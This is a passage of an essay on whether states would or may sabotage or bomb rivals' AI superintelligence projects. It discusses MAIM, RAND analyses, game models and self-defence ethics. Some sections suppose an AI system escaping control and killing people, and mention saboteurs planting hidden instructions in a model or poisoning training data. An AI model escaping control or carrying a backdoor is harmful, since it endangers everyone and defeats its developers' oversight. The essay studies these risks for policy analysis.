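They also claim that MAIM already describes relations between the AI powers, because data centres are so hard to protect. No current defence can stop a hypersonic missile from hitting an above-ground data centre. Building one underground would take three to five times as long and could cost several hundred billion dollars, and it would still be vulnerable to insiders and hackers. Sabotage is to be expected if *any* capable rival finds a project intolerable, so whether it happens depends on the most fearful government, as with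 the ten neighbours.

This shows that rivals could sabotage a project, but not that they would. Hendrycks and colleagues support the prediction with two examples from the nuclear age. Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and American officials considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack happened. The United States had a nuclear monopoly and still let the Soviet Union build a bomb. The nuclear programmes that governments did bomb, in Iraq, Syria and Iran, belonged to countries much weaker than a great power. A superintelligence might alarm governments more than the bomb did, but on this record great powers have let dangerous rivals catch up.

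Covert sabotage is also an awkward way to deter a rival. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that saboteurs have cover because training runs often go wrong for ordinary reasons. But developers who mistake sabotage for a software bug will fix the problem and try again, without learning that a rival objects to their project. It would help if every side's readiness to sabotage were common knowledge, as Hendrycks and colleagues want. A government could announce that it was prepared to sabotage dangerous projects and still conceal each operation.

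Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, had already made a related argument against an American race to superintelligence. The race makes sense only if superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and states act rationally to survive. But if both assumptions are true, the rival has reason to risk a great-power war rather than lose. This is a good reply to anyone who wants to race and expects the rival to accept defeat, but it does not show that governments hold these assumptions.

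### When the pressure to attack would be strongest

Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper, developed a framework for judging when AGI might tempt a state to attack. RAND, the American research organisation, published a version of the study. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, the newsletter of a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, quotes its four variables:

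- the expected shift in the balance of power
- how well force or sabotage would work
- how much it would cost
- whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable

The fourth variable covers both armed attack and excessive demands from a stronger rival, so it includes the commitment problem that led A to strike.

RAND's researchers think an attack is most likely if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, that change will be rapid, and that whoever develops it first will gain a lasting lead. If AI instead spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, a country that is behind can hope to catch up.

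*Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* applies the framework to three scenarios and concludes that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, but that a country is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. This differs from the usual picture of MAIM, in which the lagging country attacks the leader. One plausible reason is that a country with AGI would know what the technology could do and might have better weapons. A country without it would have to attack a stronger opponent to stop a project that might fail anyway.

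These are judgements about scenarios, not measured frequencies, and even a low probability of nuclear war is a large expected harm.

### Whether AGI would undo nuclear deterrence

Fearon himself doubts that AGI would shift power much between nuclear-armed countries. His essay appears in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection commissioned by RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania.

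To escape nuclear deterrence, a country would have to destroy all of its rival's nuclear weapons in one strike or build a nearly perfect defence against them. Fearon thinks AGI is unlikely to make either possible. A disarming strike would depend on thousands of steps going right the first time, and no country could rehearse it under real conditions. The rival could make such a strike harder by adding decoys, moving its weapons, or hiding small bombs inside the attacker's territory.

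An attacker could be very likely to destroy any one weapon and still be unlikely to destroy them all. Suppose the rival has 200 weapons and AGI gives the attacker a 99% chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, the probability of destroying all 200 is 0.99^200, or about 13%. Even at 99.9% per weapon, there is about an 18% chance that at least one survives. Fearon adds that without realistic tests, the attacker could not trust figures like these.

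If Fearon is right, a country with well-protected nuclear weapons need not fear conquest by a rival with AGI, so it has less reason to attack that rival. He points to North Korea, which has a tiny economy but is fairly safe from invasion. Nuclear weapons also make general war so destructive that, under Powell's condition, even a large shift in power need not cause it.

Fearon's older argument leaves this question partly open, because a declining state may fear a bad peace even if it does not fear conquest. He accepts that AI could help a country seize marginal territory, but he thinks a nuclear state could resist demands on its vital interests by raising the risk of nuclear war. The shift in power would then be much smaller, though there would still be something worth fighting over. He also admits that his case would fail if AGI could control the minds of a country's leaders or commanders,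 though he considers this fanciful.

### What leaders believe and what deters them

Leaders unfamiliar with Fearon's work might still panic. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist, argues in the same collection that stability depends mainly on what leaders expect AGI to do, whether or not they are right. If they believe a rival is about to make their nuclear weapons useless, they will be alarmed even if the rival cannot do it.

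Most discussions of whether a state would attack concentrate on its motive, but Mueller points out that a frightened government still has to conclude that attacking would leave it better off. Wars between states are rare even though hostility between them is common, and Mueller sees no obvious reason why deterrence should work less well in disputes over AI. China, for example, could not fire missiles at American data centres anonymously and would have to expect a military response.

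Deterrence is weaker against attacks that are small, cheap and deniable. Suppose a successful hacking operation would be worth 100 times what it costs the attacker. Better defences might cut its chance of success from 20% to 5%, but it would still be worth trying, since any chance above 1% is enough. Threatening to retaliate in kind may not help either. A country losing the race might readily accept the loss of some of its own data centres in exchange for damaging more important ones in the leading country. Mueller notes, however, that attacks small enough to hide may also do less damage.

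China may not want to stop American progress. Mueller suggests that its leaders might let American firms build AGI first, copy the research, and try to put it to better use. In that case they would want spies in American laboratories, and sabotage would destroy the research they hoped to copy. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, finds that AGI is moving up Beijing's list of AI priorities. But AGI does not guide China's AI community as it does Silicon Valley, and it might never do so.

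This weakens the claim that MAIM already exists. A Chinese government that does not expect AGI to transform the balance of power has little reason to start a crisis over an American data centre. Its view could change quickly after an impressive demonstration, or if American officials kept insisting that the winner of the race would dominate the world. Mueller advises the leading country not to oversell AGI's military potential, though he recognises that AI companies raising money have strong incentives to exaggerate it.

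Analysts also disagree about whether a faster race would be more dangerous. In Burdette and Demelash's framework, rapid change adds to the pressure to strike, because a country that falls behind quickly has less hope of recovering. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, argues that the main danger is a long period of uncertainty before AGI, when rivals may misjudge each other's capabilities. She thinks a faster and more transparent race could be more stable. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, argues that competition makes developers cut corners and leaves little time to agree on safeguards. Kreps's argument depends heavily on transparency, which a government that thinks it is winning may not want to provide.

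### Putting numbers on the prediction

Delaney, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, splits MAIM into three premises and gives his own estimate for each in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence). For simplicity, he assumes that the United States is in the lead and China is considering an attack.

| Premise | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China expects that it would lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence | 70% |
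| If so, China's attacks delay American AI development by at least six months | 60% |
| If so, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% |

Multiplying the three probabilities (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6) gives Delaney's estimate of about a 25% chance that MAIM slows AI development by at least six months, and quite possibly by much longer.

However, the third premise matters less than the first two for whether states would strike. The first two together imply a 42% chance that China carries out attacks serious enough to cause a six-month delay. This includes a 17% chance that China does so and the United States does not back down, the outcome with the greatest danger of a wider war. The 42% excludes sabotage that causes only a four-month delay, so the chance of some kind of attack must be higher.

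Delaney's list of possible measures runs from cyberattacks and covert sabotage to nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, which would disable electronics across a continent. He thinks each step is much less likely than the one before it, so most of these attacks would not be bombings. His estimate is therefore compatible with RAND's view that war is improbable.

Delaney gives several reasons for expecting an attack. Once nobody could stop the United States from doing as it liked, China would not trust it to respect Chinese sovereignty, and an American promise of restraint would be hard to enforce. He considers whether the United States could train its AI systems to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, and to block any attempt to build a replacement without this safeguard. But he doubts that the United States would accept such strict limits on itself.

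However, Delaney expects China to fear escalation and to hope it can catch up by copying American work. It would also be hard to decide when to attack because, unlike a nuclear strike, which is a single event, a country's data centres can expand gradually without giving its rival an obvious moment to intervene. Delaney notes that vague threats can still deter. Russia does not know exactly which incursion would lead a NATO country to shoot down one of its aircraft, but it would probably be bolder if it knew that none would. A rival could also show where its limits lie by starting with minor sabotage and then stopping to negotiate.

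The total is sensitive to small changes in the estimates. It would be 15% if each were ten percentage points lower and 39% if each were ten points higher. The governments would also try to predict each other. China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to retaliate, and the United States is less likely to race if it expects to be attacked and to give in. If both anticipated these responses, MAIM might succeed without any sabotage, and a researcher looking for attacks would wrongly conclude that the theory had failed.

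### How long sabotage would delay a project

Delaney's second premise requires attacks to cause a delay of at least six months, and whether sabotage could do this is disputed. Hendrycks and colleagues stress how easily a rival could disrupt a training run or damage a data centre's cooling or power systems. Delaney agrees that computing power is currently very concentrated. He adds that a saboteur might plant hidden instructions in a model, or merely claim to have done so, which might make the developers afraid to use the model for military work.

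Mueller argues that the American AI industry is so large that crippling it with physical attacks would take far more than a few strikes that killed hardly anyone. Developers might also move underground or spread a training run across many sites, though Delaney points out that this would take time and money and could let China catch up.

Part of this disagreement is about what a strike would target. Ruining one training run is much easier than stopping a whole industry from starting another. Even if their buildings were destroyed, researchers would keep what they had learned, and they may have copies of their models elsewhere.

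An attacker would therefore have to strike repeatedly. Suppose that a project needs 24 months of undisturbed work, and that the attacker can strike every 9 months and set it back by 6 months each time. The project would finish after 54 months, despite five attacks. If the developers dispersed their equipment after the first attack, so that each later one set them back only 2 months, they would finish after 34 months. The attacker would then have delayed the project by 10 months with three attacks, each of which could have started a war.

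The delay could be valuable if governments used the time to reach an agreement or make AI safer. But a strike could also make the target more determined to continue, as the Osirak raid did in Iraq. And if the United States was only three months ahead, a six-month delay would put China three months ahead, giving the United States the same reason to sabotage Chinese projects. Delaney thinks China could make retaliation less likely by limiting its own AI development too. A country that attacked because it feared superintelligence might well accept such a limit, but one that wanted to win the race would not.

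What governments do now will partly determine how vulnerable AI projects are. RAND's researchers, quoted by Clark, recommend dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres so that a rival has less to gain from an attack. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favours resilience, rather than trying to win the race or slow it down. Someone who wants MAIM to work has reason to want projects to stay vulnerable. Delaney notes that such a person might oppose the strictest cybersecurity, because a rival that can see into a project and disrupt it by hacking is less likely to bomb it.

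### Game models and exercises

RAND has also studied the race with models based on the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if they both cooperated. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, the choice is whether to accelerate development. RAND's newsletter *The Race to AGI* (2025) reports the finding that the United States and China could face such a dilemma, with each pushing ahead for fear of what would happen if it slowed down. This model helps explain why countries would race, but not whether one would attack a rival's project.

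*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models sabotage directly. In its basic game, which the United States and China play once, mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth, but the dominant outcome is that both adopt a policy of sabotage. The following payoffs are invented but have the structure of a prisoner's dilemma, with the American payoff first in each pair.

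| | China refrains | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| United States refrains | 5, 5 | 2, 6 |
| United States sabotages | 6, 2 | 3, 3 |

If China refrains, the United States gets 6 from sabotage and 5 from restraint. If China sabotages, the United States gets 3 from sabotage and 2 from restraint. Sabotage is better in both cases, and China is in the same position, so each side ends up with 3 when it could have had 5 if both had refrained. In Nozick's game, by contrast, two people who try to stop each other do no worse than two who leave each other alone.

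Root then adds repeated play, the possibility of preemptive strikes, and powerful new weapons that an AGI breakthrough might produce. He finds that each makes competition and instability worse. The effect of repetition is surprising because players who meet again can usually reward cooperation and punish betrayal. But a player who expects a breakthrough to end the contest may have less reason to worry about later punishment.

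Root's results are more hopeful when he includes dangers that build up over time and threaten both countries, such as misuse, the spread of dangerous systems, or AI that does not do what its developers intended. Suppose that, in the game with invented payoffs, both countries lose 2 whenever either one sabotages the other, because secrecy and haste make a disaster more likely. Sabotaging a peaceful rival is now worth 4, less than the 5 from mutual restraint. But if the rival is going to sabotage anyway, restraint is worth 0 and sabotage is worth 1. The shared danger therefore makes cooperation possible in this game, but each country does better to refrain only if it thinks there is more than a 50% chance that the other will too.

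The conclusions of models like these depend on the payoffs the modeller chooses. If the United States expected to lose 2 or more from Chinese retaliation after an unprovoked attack, it would prefer restraint in the first table as well. The models also leave out the private companies that make many of the important decisions about American AI.

In exercises, people make the decisions, so the results don't depend on fixed payoffs. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a series of RAND exercises in which participants took part in a crisis meeting led by a simulated national security adviser. The scenario combined a huge Chinese AI effort with an American company's claim to have built AGI, and the players stressed the need to understand and verify what was happening. This suggests that officials might first ask for better information rather than order an attack. But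 the players knew that nobody would die if they were wrong, and a group of Americans cannot show what Chinese leaders would do.

### Proposals to plan for strikes, and attacks in wartime

Some analysts want the American government to prepare for the decision. CNAS's report recommends that Washington run an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. According to press reports, its author, Jacob Stokes, also wrote that in some circumstances the government should consider military strikes on the data centres behind a Chinese AGI system, even before China had finished it. Officials would have to choose targets and weapons and consider whether the strikes could lead to a general war.

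A think tank's recommendation is weak evidence of what a government will do. Planning can also make an attack less likely, because officials who work through the likely retaliation may decide it is not worth the risk. The same report recommends diplomatic channels with China on AI, and says the United States should prepare to steal or reverse-engineer AGI if China builds it first. The United States would not need to prepare for that if it were sure to stop China from building AGI first. CNAS also thinks prospects for diplomacy have improved since the two countries' leaders discussed AI in May 2026 and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks.

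In March 2026, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States. The attacks show that large commercial data centres are vulnerable and that a state at war may hit them. But Iran was already fighting, and nothing about the attacks suggests that it was trying to stop anyone from building AGI.

A physical attack on an AI project may be most likely during a war that started for another reason, since a government that would never start a war over a data centre might readily bomb one when already at war. Mueller notes that if China and the United States fought over Taiwan, either might attack the other's AI industry to weaken its economy or armed forces, even if the war had nothing to do with AI. Delaney thinks that Chinese attacks on American data centres would seem less extreme once such a war had begun.

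## Whether striking a rival's AI project could be self-defence

A state that would gain by sabotaging a rival's AI project still needs to justify doing so, and supporters of MAIM appeal to self-defence. In the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) call the threat to sabotage superintelligence projects "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that this description "mistakes self-defense for aggression". They argue that the state seeking total dominance is the coercive one, and that seeking it can count as an act of war.

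### The dispute over MAIM

The RAND critics doubt that either side could know enough to justify an attack. As Mazarr restates their case in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be reliable enough to start a war over, and there is no obvious threshold for striking. Each side would watch the other with near paranoia, and the result could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr adds that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons.

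Rehman and colleagues also doubt that the threat would deter anyone. A state that gives up its programme loses about as much as a state whose programme is sabotaged, so it may as well carry on and hope to finish first.

Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a state with superintelligence could overpower its rivals. Its lead could grow very fast if it reached what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research without human involvement. Other states could not rely on its promises. For example, American assurances of peaceful use would not reassure Russia. They therefore expect powerful states to see such a rival as an imminent threat to their existence, and think that threatening sabotage can be a proportionate response to a bid for complete power.

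Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence would cause false alarms, with or without MAIM. Inspections, regular talks and gradual escalation would make mistakes less likely. Few people yet see building superintelligence as a grave provocation, but Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to change, and point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930.

Hendrycks and Khoja have a good reply to the charge that MAIM creates the danger, but it does not give anyone a right to strike. If leaders will see a rival as an imminent threat, they have a motive for force, but seeing a threat does not establish that the rival is about to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja also describe the threat of sabotage as an effort to maintain a balance of power, which European governments once used to defend preventive war. They compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme,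 where the evidence that Iran had decided to attack was weak.

The law does not currently treat a bid for AI dominance as an act of war. In the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data*, the lawyers Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen conclude that China's development of AI is extremely unlikely to amount to an imminent armed attack on the United States, so the United States could not respond in self-defence. A state that has suffered a legal wrong may sometimes take countermeasures, which are acts that would otherwise be unlawful, but in most cases China's AI development would not be unlawful interference in American affairs either. Hendrycks and Khoja expect states to accept such strikes one day, and norms may change, but their forecast does not make a strike lawful now.

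Morally, much depends on what "a bid for dominance" means. Carayannis and Draper distinguish a war in which a state uses a superintelligent system from one that the system wages on its own behalf. Under Nozick's further-decision test, it also matters whether the state already plans to use the system against others. The verdicts that follow extend Nozick's argument to superintelligence, which he did not write about. Neither Hendrycks and Khoja nor their RAND critics use his test.

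### A rival that might attack later

Suppose that Y is building a superintelligence to cure diseases, run its factories and modernise its army, and has no plan to attack or coerce anyone. Once the system works, Y's leaders may discover that they could disarm X in an afternoon, and may be tempted to do so. But X will be harmed in this way only if they choose to act. Under Nozick's test, Y is therefore like a state that is merely arming, and X may not strike. Y has a stronger case against being struck than most states that arm, because AI has many more peaceful uses than tanks.

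X's inability to trust Y does not change this verdict. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, explain that trust would be hard to establish, partly because governments change. Leaders who would never exploit supremacy may lose office, or may become more aggressive once supremacy is within reach. X has good reason to fear that Y may later decide to exploit supremacy, but nobody in Y has made that decision.

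Superintelligence makes it harder to accept Nozick's reply that X may have to wait even if it will be weaker later. A state that falls behind in tanks can build more, but if AI research accelerates itself, X might never catch up and could be helpless by the time Y decided to attack. This resembles the case in which Y is about to make its arms factories invulnerable. Anyone who would let X strike has to show that the danger is great enough to override the rights of people in Y who have done nothing wrong.

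The harm that a rival's AI project threatens is easy to exaggerate. Delaney counts China as "near-totally disempowered" if the Communist Party has lost power entirely, or if China is no longer a great power. American forces might cause the first by overthrowing the government. The second could happen without anyone violating China's rights, much as Britain lost its rank in the twentieth century. A state deciding whether to strike a rival's project may count conquest as a harm that force could avert, but not the loss of its place among the great powers.

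### A plan to subjugate others

Now suppose that Y's cabinet has decided to build a superintelligence to disarm X and dictate terms to it. Each training run is then a planned step toward that goal, and X may act before Y has finished, just as it may act against a state that is raising an army for an invasion it has announced. If this is what Hendrycks and Khoja mean by a bid for dominance, they are right that Y is the aggressor even if X uses force first.

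X would have to prove that Y had such a plan, and public statements are poor evidence of one. Katzke and Futerman quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who hoped that democracies would use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and an "eternal 1991". They reasonably think such language alarms China and Russia. But Amodei does not command an army, and the United States did not conquer Russia after 1991. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Trump's claim that whoever wins AI wins. Walzer would count this among the boasts that do not justify a first strike.

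A frightened government may not distinguish a company's ambitions from those of its state. Patell and Guest cite research that found Chinese military writers treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, a private firm, as an extension of American power. A government that thinks this way could mistake what an executive hopes to do for something the rival government has decided to do.

Hendrycks and Khoja think a rival's belligerent intentions will be clear if it hardens its AI projects against attack and refuses inspections and negotiations, even after others have taken milder measures. The refusal to negotiate is some evidence, but X cannot use the hardening to distinguish a conqueror from a cautious defender, because a peaceful state would also protect its laboratories if its rivals had announced that they were ready to sabotage them. RAND's researchers recommend this kind of protection as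 a way to *prevent* war.

X may not even know how far Y has got. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states would find it harder to observe one another's progress than MAIM assumes. Evidence of intention may not exist at all for automated cyber operations, according to International Law Blog's *Artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace* (2026), so the law relies increasingly on objective criteria. Inspectors could apply objective criteria to AI too, by measuring computing power or checking whether AI systems are designing their successors. They would learn what Y could do and how soon, but not whether it planned to subjugate X.

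### A system that escapes control

Y's leaders might also cause a catastrophe without wanting to harm anyone. Rendall and colleagues regard this as the new danger in an AI race. States in earlier arms races risked falling behind or starting a war, but nobody had to worry that the weapons would take over.

Suppose Y starts a programme in which AI systems design their successors with little human oversight, and that this has a 5% chance of producing a system that escapes and kills people in every country. If we apply Nozick's test and imagine that Y's leaders have become permanently unwilling to attack anybody, the 5% chance remains, because nobody in Y has to make another wrong decision before X suffers. The programme therefore resembles Nozick's roulette wheel, where a small chance of harm was enough to justify force. So a low probability of escape may justify a strike even though a much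 higher probability of future aggression would not.

Hendrycks and Khoja come close to this argument when they write that even a state's allies would be gravely concerned if it let AI systems take over AI research, because an uncontrolled system would threaten them too. Y's good intentions would not protect an ally from this danger, even if the ally were sure of them.

The argument applies only from a certain point in the project. A data centre under construction is more like an arms factory than a roulette wheel, because Y must still decide to train a dangerous system and then to give it wide freedom. If the wrong lies in taking those steps recklessly, Y has not yet committed it.

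Hendrycks and Khoja propose that the start of fully automated AI research should trigger disruption. That is close to when the roulette comparison begins to apply. They write that most projections put superintelligence months or years after fully automated research begins, which would give other states time to respond. Abecassis, one of their critics, thinks the gap might be only days or weeks. If he is right, X's last chance to act may come before Y has done anything that entitles X to use force, and the argument from loss of control would justify force only once it was too late to help.

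### Whether the system's own choices count

An escaped AI system might harm people by making plans and choosing among them, so it may seem that a further decision comes between Y's programme and the harm after all.

Nozick's principle protects people if their acts would lead to wrong only through a further decision to do wrong that they *themselves* make. It does not protect a man who releases a tiger in a crowded street, because the tiger chooses whom to attack but does not decide to do wrong. The crowd need not wait for the tiger to choose before stopping him. If an AI system has no more grasp of right and wrong than a tiger, its choices do not protect Y either.

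If the system is a responsible agent, Y's developers look more like parents whose child may grow up to be a murderer. We let people have children even though the children might choose to commit crimes. But parents do not make thousands of copies of a child, or decide how much power to give it before they know how it will behave. Nozick's principle does not settle this case, because he left open some questions about when others may prohibit acts that help someone else do wrong. It is hard to believe, however, that Y could make it wrong to interfere with its programme by making the system more fully responsible for the people it killed.

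### Uncertain risks and the striker's own projects

Nobody can calculate the chance that an AI system will escape, and Katzke and Futerman take no position on it. They argue that people who expect a superintelligence to overpower a great power's armed forces should also expect it to be able to overpower the state that built it. They also argue that rushing makes loss of control more likely, because developers would finish the system before they had adequate ways to control it.

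These are reasons to take the risk seriously, but they do not show that it is 5% rather than 0.01%. A state that wanted to cripple a competitor could adopt whichever estimate suited it. Outside assessors would help, although even honest ones may disagree widely on this question.

X must also consider how much a strike on one project would reduce the total danger. Suppose three countries, including X, each have a project with an independent 10% chance of disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. If X destroys Y's project, the chance falls to 19%. X could achieve the same reduction by closing its own project, which would kill nobody, so it should do that first if its aim is to prevent a disaster.

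The same reasoning would make X a target. If a 10% risk permits X to strike Y's project, and X's project is equally risky, then Y may strike X's, and every other country, including their allies, may strike both. X's recklessness does not make Y's programme any safer, so X might still be justified in stopping it. But X could not complain if others bombed its own data centres. X may answer that its safety measures are better than Y's. It may be right, but most governments will believe this about their own projects, and other countries have no reason to believe X unless they can inspect its project.

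A strike again raises the question of whether the people it would kill are liable to be killed. On McMahan's view, a director who hides evidence that the system is dangerous may be responsible for the threat. A technician who reasonably believes the director's assurances has little responsibility, and a guard at the power station has hardly any. X would have to show that the danger was grave enough to override the rights of the technician and the guard.

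It is easier to show that a strike is in the interest of most people in Y here than in an ordinary preventive war, because an escaped AI system might kill them too, whereas an invasion of X would leave them alive. Suppose a strike would cut the chance that everyone in Y dies from 10% to 5%, and would expose an ordinary resident to a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying in the raid. The strike is then in her interest, even if she disagrees about the danger. It is not in the interest of the night shift at the data centre, who would almost certainly die, and it may not be in the ordinary resident's interest either if the raid could start a nuclear war.

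### The danger of starting a war

X's strike must also satisfy proportionality. Suppose that Y's project has a 10% chance of causing a harm of 100, in whatever units we choose, and that a strike would halve this chance. The strike would save

(0.10 − 0.05) × 100 = 5

But if it also had a 10% chance of starting a war that cost 60, the expected cost of the war would be

0.10 × 60 = 6

X would do more harm than good, even without counting the people killed in the raid. If the chance of war were only 5%, the expected harm would fall to 3, and the strike would prevent more harm than it caused. The result therefore depends as much on how Y would react as on how dangerous its AI is.

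The strike may also fail to halve the danger if Y reacts as Iraq did to the Osirak raid. Suppose a strike has a 60% chance of ending Y's project, and that otherwise Y starts again in secret and rushes, raising the chance of disaster to 20%. The chance of disaster after a strike is then 0.4 × 20%, or 8%, only 2 percentage points lower than the 10% without a strike.

Someone might object that human extinction is far worse than any war, and put the harm at 10,000 instead of 100. Halving even a 1% chance of it would then reduce the expected harm by 50, well over the 6. With a large enough harm, almost any suspicion would justify bombing. The simple probability view has the same problem, and Nozick's test does not remove it for projects on the roulette side of his line. He set no lower limit on the probability, and such a limit would matter a great deal for loss of control.

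### Sabotage, bombing and threats

A state that corrupts a rival's training data takes a smaller risk than one that bombs its data centres. In the same units, suppose sabotage would lower the chance of disaster from 10% to 8%, preventing 2 units of expected harm, but carry a 1% chance of a war that would do 60 units of harm. The expected harm from war is 0.6, which is less than 2, so sabotage passes a test that the bombing failed. Sabotage would also probably kill nobody, so X would not have to show that anyone had lost the right to life. Alexander and Ferzan's idea that people can become liable to milder restrictions before they are liable to lethal force also supports the view that sabotage is easier to justify than bombing.

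Corn and Jensen think that the law leaves more room for sabotage too. They think poisoning a rival's data probably would not count as a use of force, and if it does not, X need not claim self-defence. But international law also forbids a state to coerce another in matters the other is entitled to decide for itself. Whether sabotage breaks this rule depends mainly on the saboteur's aim. If the United States corrupted data to dictate China's actions, that might be unlawful coercion. Corn and Jensen do not advocate sabotage, but they think a carefully designed operation could avoid both prohibitions.

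This result is awkward for MAIM, which is meant to make rivals change their policies. A hacker who quietly sabotages a training run might not be engaging in coercion, but a government that announces it will keep sabotaging runs until its rival stops is plainly trying to dictate the rival's choices. Rehman and colleagues' description of the threat as coercive is therefore more accurate than Hendrycks and Khoja allow, though coercion can be justified, as it would be against a state planning conquest.

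Sabotage can also do more damage than its planners expect. Corn and Jensen say that doctored software the United States supplied to the Soviet Union in the early 1980s led to a major pipeline disaster. Sabotaging AI carries a special danger, because tampering with a system's training to make it fail might also make it harder to control.

A threat that succeeds does no damage. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a possible future in which states hold back dangerous AI development only because they expect others to sabotage it. Nozick likewise allowed X to threaten to attack the superdevice unless Y dismantled it, but he thought X could rightly carry out that threat. If bombing Y's project would be wrong, X cannot excuse the threat by hoping never to act on it. X's leaders would have formed a conditional intention to kill people in Y without justification, and on McMahan's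 view a wrongful intention can itself make someone liable to defensive force.

MAIM would involve action as well as threats. Hendrycks and Khoja stress that states would disrupt a rival's project whenever they saw it as an imminent threat, rather than depend on retaliation. Mazarr objects that this inverts the logic of nuclear deterrence, because each side would be permanently ready to strike first.

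### Alternatives to force

X must also show that no less harmful option would work. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. He would support the promise with better intelligence, enough investment to avoid falling far behind, and broad preparations against cyberattacks, engineered diseases and other dangers. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small advances, and sooner in some fields than in others. If he is right, X will not face a single moment when it must strike or submit. He concedes that the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to be enough, and that leaders who expect a sudden change may still act rashly.

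Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy includes making the AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter new weapons that an adversary builds with AI. Nozick's principle still allows a state to take such measures when its rival is arming.

Y can also help. Patell and Guest consider how the United States could show that it would not use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival. It could make its promises more damaging to break, for instance by making them publicly, or take steps that would make it difficult or impossible to destroy its rivals. Developers could also train AI models to follow rules that include respect for other countries' sovereignty. Public promises are the weakest of these options, because an aggressive government could pretend to be restrained until it was supreme, and its voters might not punish it for deceiving an adversary.

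However, Patell and Guest point out that a rival need not be fully convinced. Suppose China thinks there is a 50% chance that superintelligence can give one country supremacy, a 50% chance that the United States would be that country, and a 40% chance that it would then destroy China's government. The combined probability is 10%. If American restraint lowered the 40% to 20%, the combined probability would fall to 5%. The strike in the earlier example achieved the same reduction, but with a 10% risk of war.

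Promises of this kind do little about loss of control, because Y's system could escape even if Y keeps its promise not to use it against X. Dispersed and hardened data centres might even make an escaped system harder to shut down. Addressing this danger would require limits on what states build.

Katzke and Futerman think such limits are possible because the race is a "trust dilemma". Each side would rather hold back if the other does, unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, and races only because it expects the other to race. They argue that inspectors could distinguish a superintelligence project from ordinary commercial AI, so states could check that nobody was cheating. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, argues that a negotiated slowdown would be better for the United States than war with China, even though it would mean giving up some American AI development.

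Hendrycks and Khoja reply that states will not hurry to accept inspections without a strong reason, and that the threat of sabotage gives them one. They may be right that pressure helps. But if the threat is useful because it leads to an agreement, X should try to reach that agreement before carrying out the threat.

The United States and China have at least started talking about AI. Carnegie Endowment (2026) says their first AI dialogue, in Geneva in 2024, failed because the two sides had different aims. The Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent diplomats who wanted relief from export controls. According to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, the two countries then went two years without direct talks on AI safety, until their presidents agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to set up a new dialogue. Quartz (2026)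 reported plans for a first meeting in September, with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leading the American side.

After Trump and Xi met again in late September, Washington announced a channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The next exchange is due by November. The channel could stop a government from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it does not limit what either country may build. The Carnegie Endowment would reject any deal that traded advanced chips for Chinese safety commitments, and it considers a broad détente over AI unrealistic. Even so, a state that bombed its rival's data centres weeks before a scheduled meeting could hardly claim it had no alternative, unless it had evidence that a dangerous system was about to escape.

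### Enforcing a treaty by airstrike

States might also use force to uphold a rule they had already agreed on. In March 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who believes that superintelligence would kill everyone, called in TIME for a worldwide ban on large AI training runs. He wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, even in a country outside the agreement, and should accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent extinction.

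Many readers took this as a call for preventive war. The proposal differs from MAIM because the states enforcing the ban would also have to obey it. They could not bomb a competitor's project and then complete their own, and every government would know in advance what was forbidden. A state that had joined the treaty would also have agreed to the rule and the penalty. This matters legally as well as morally, since Corn and Jensen list the consent of the affected state as one of the exceptions to international law's ban on the use of force.

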